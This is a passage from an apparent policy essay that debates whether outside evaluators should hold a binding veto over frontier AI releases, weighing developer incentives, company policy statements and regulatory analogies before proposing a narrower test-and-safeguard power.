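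### Should an outside evaluator have a binding say?

The best argument for leaving the decision with the developer is that it knows most about the model. Its staff have seen the training data, the failed tests and the model's everyday behaviour, while Barrett and colleagues had to guess what Google DeepMind meant by severe harm. The developer must also answer to customers, investors and courts if it decides wrongly.

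An outside evaluator with a veto would have different incentives and might block too many models. Blocking a harmless model would mostly hurt the developer and its customers, while approving a dangerous one would badly damage the evaluator's reputation. There are also few qualified evaluators, so one organisation's mistaken view could hold up several companies at once.

But the developer would suffer only part of the harm from a missed danger. It collects the revenue from a release, while most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the company. The developer has better information, which is a reason to give evaluators more access, as embedded assessments do. Having that information doesn't by itself show that the developer will use it impartially.

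Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It writes in its policy that the best approach is for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. Both companies can more easily accept a rule that also binds their competitors, because a developer that is the only one to submit to a veto may fall behind.

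Other industries already give outsiders this kind of power. Charnock and colleagues point out that a US meat producer can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. But those inspectors work with detailed rules about familiar hazards, and AI evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model could automate research or help a novice build a weapon. A full veto would therefore depend heavily on its holder's personal judgement.

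A narrower power would be easier to justify. An evaluator who disagreed with a developer's judgement could require the developer to run a particular test and keep stronger safeguards in place for a fixed period until the results arrived. The developer would then learn of a real problem before the model was in general use, and a mistaken objection would only keep the safeguards in place a few weeks longer than needed.

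An evaluator's veto would have to come from a government to be worth much. A developer that granted one by contract could decline to renew the contract after the evaluator first used the veto.
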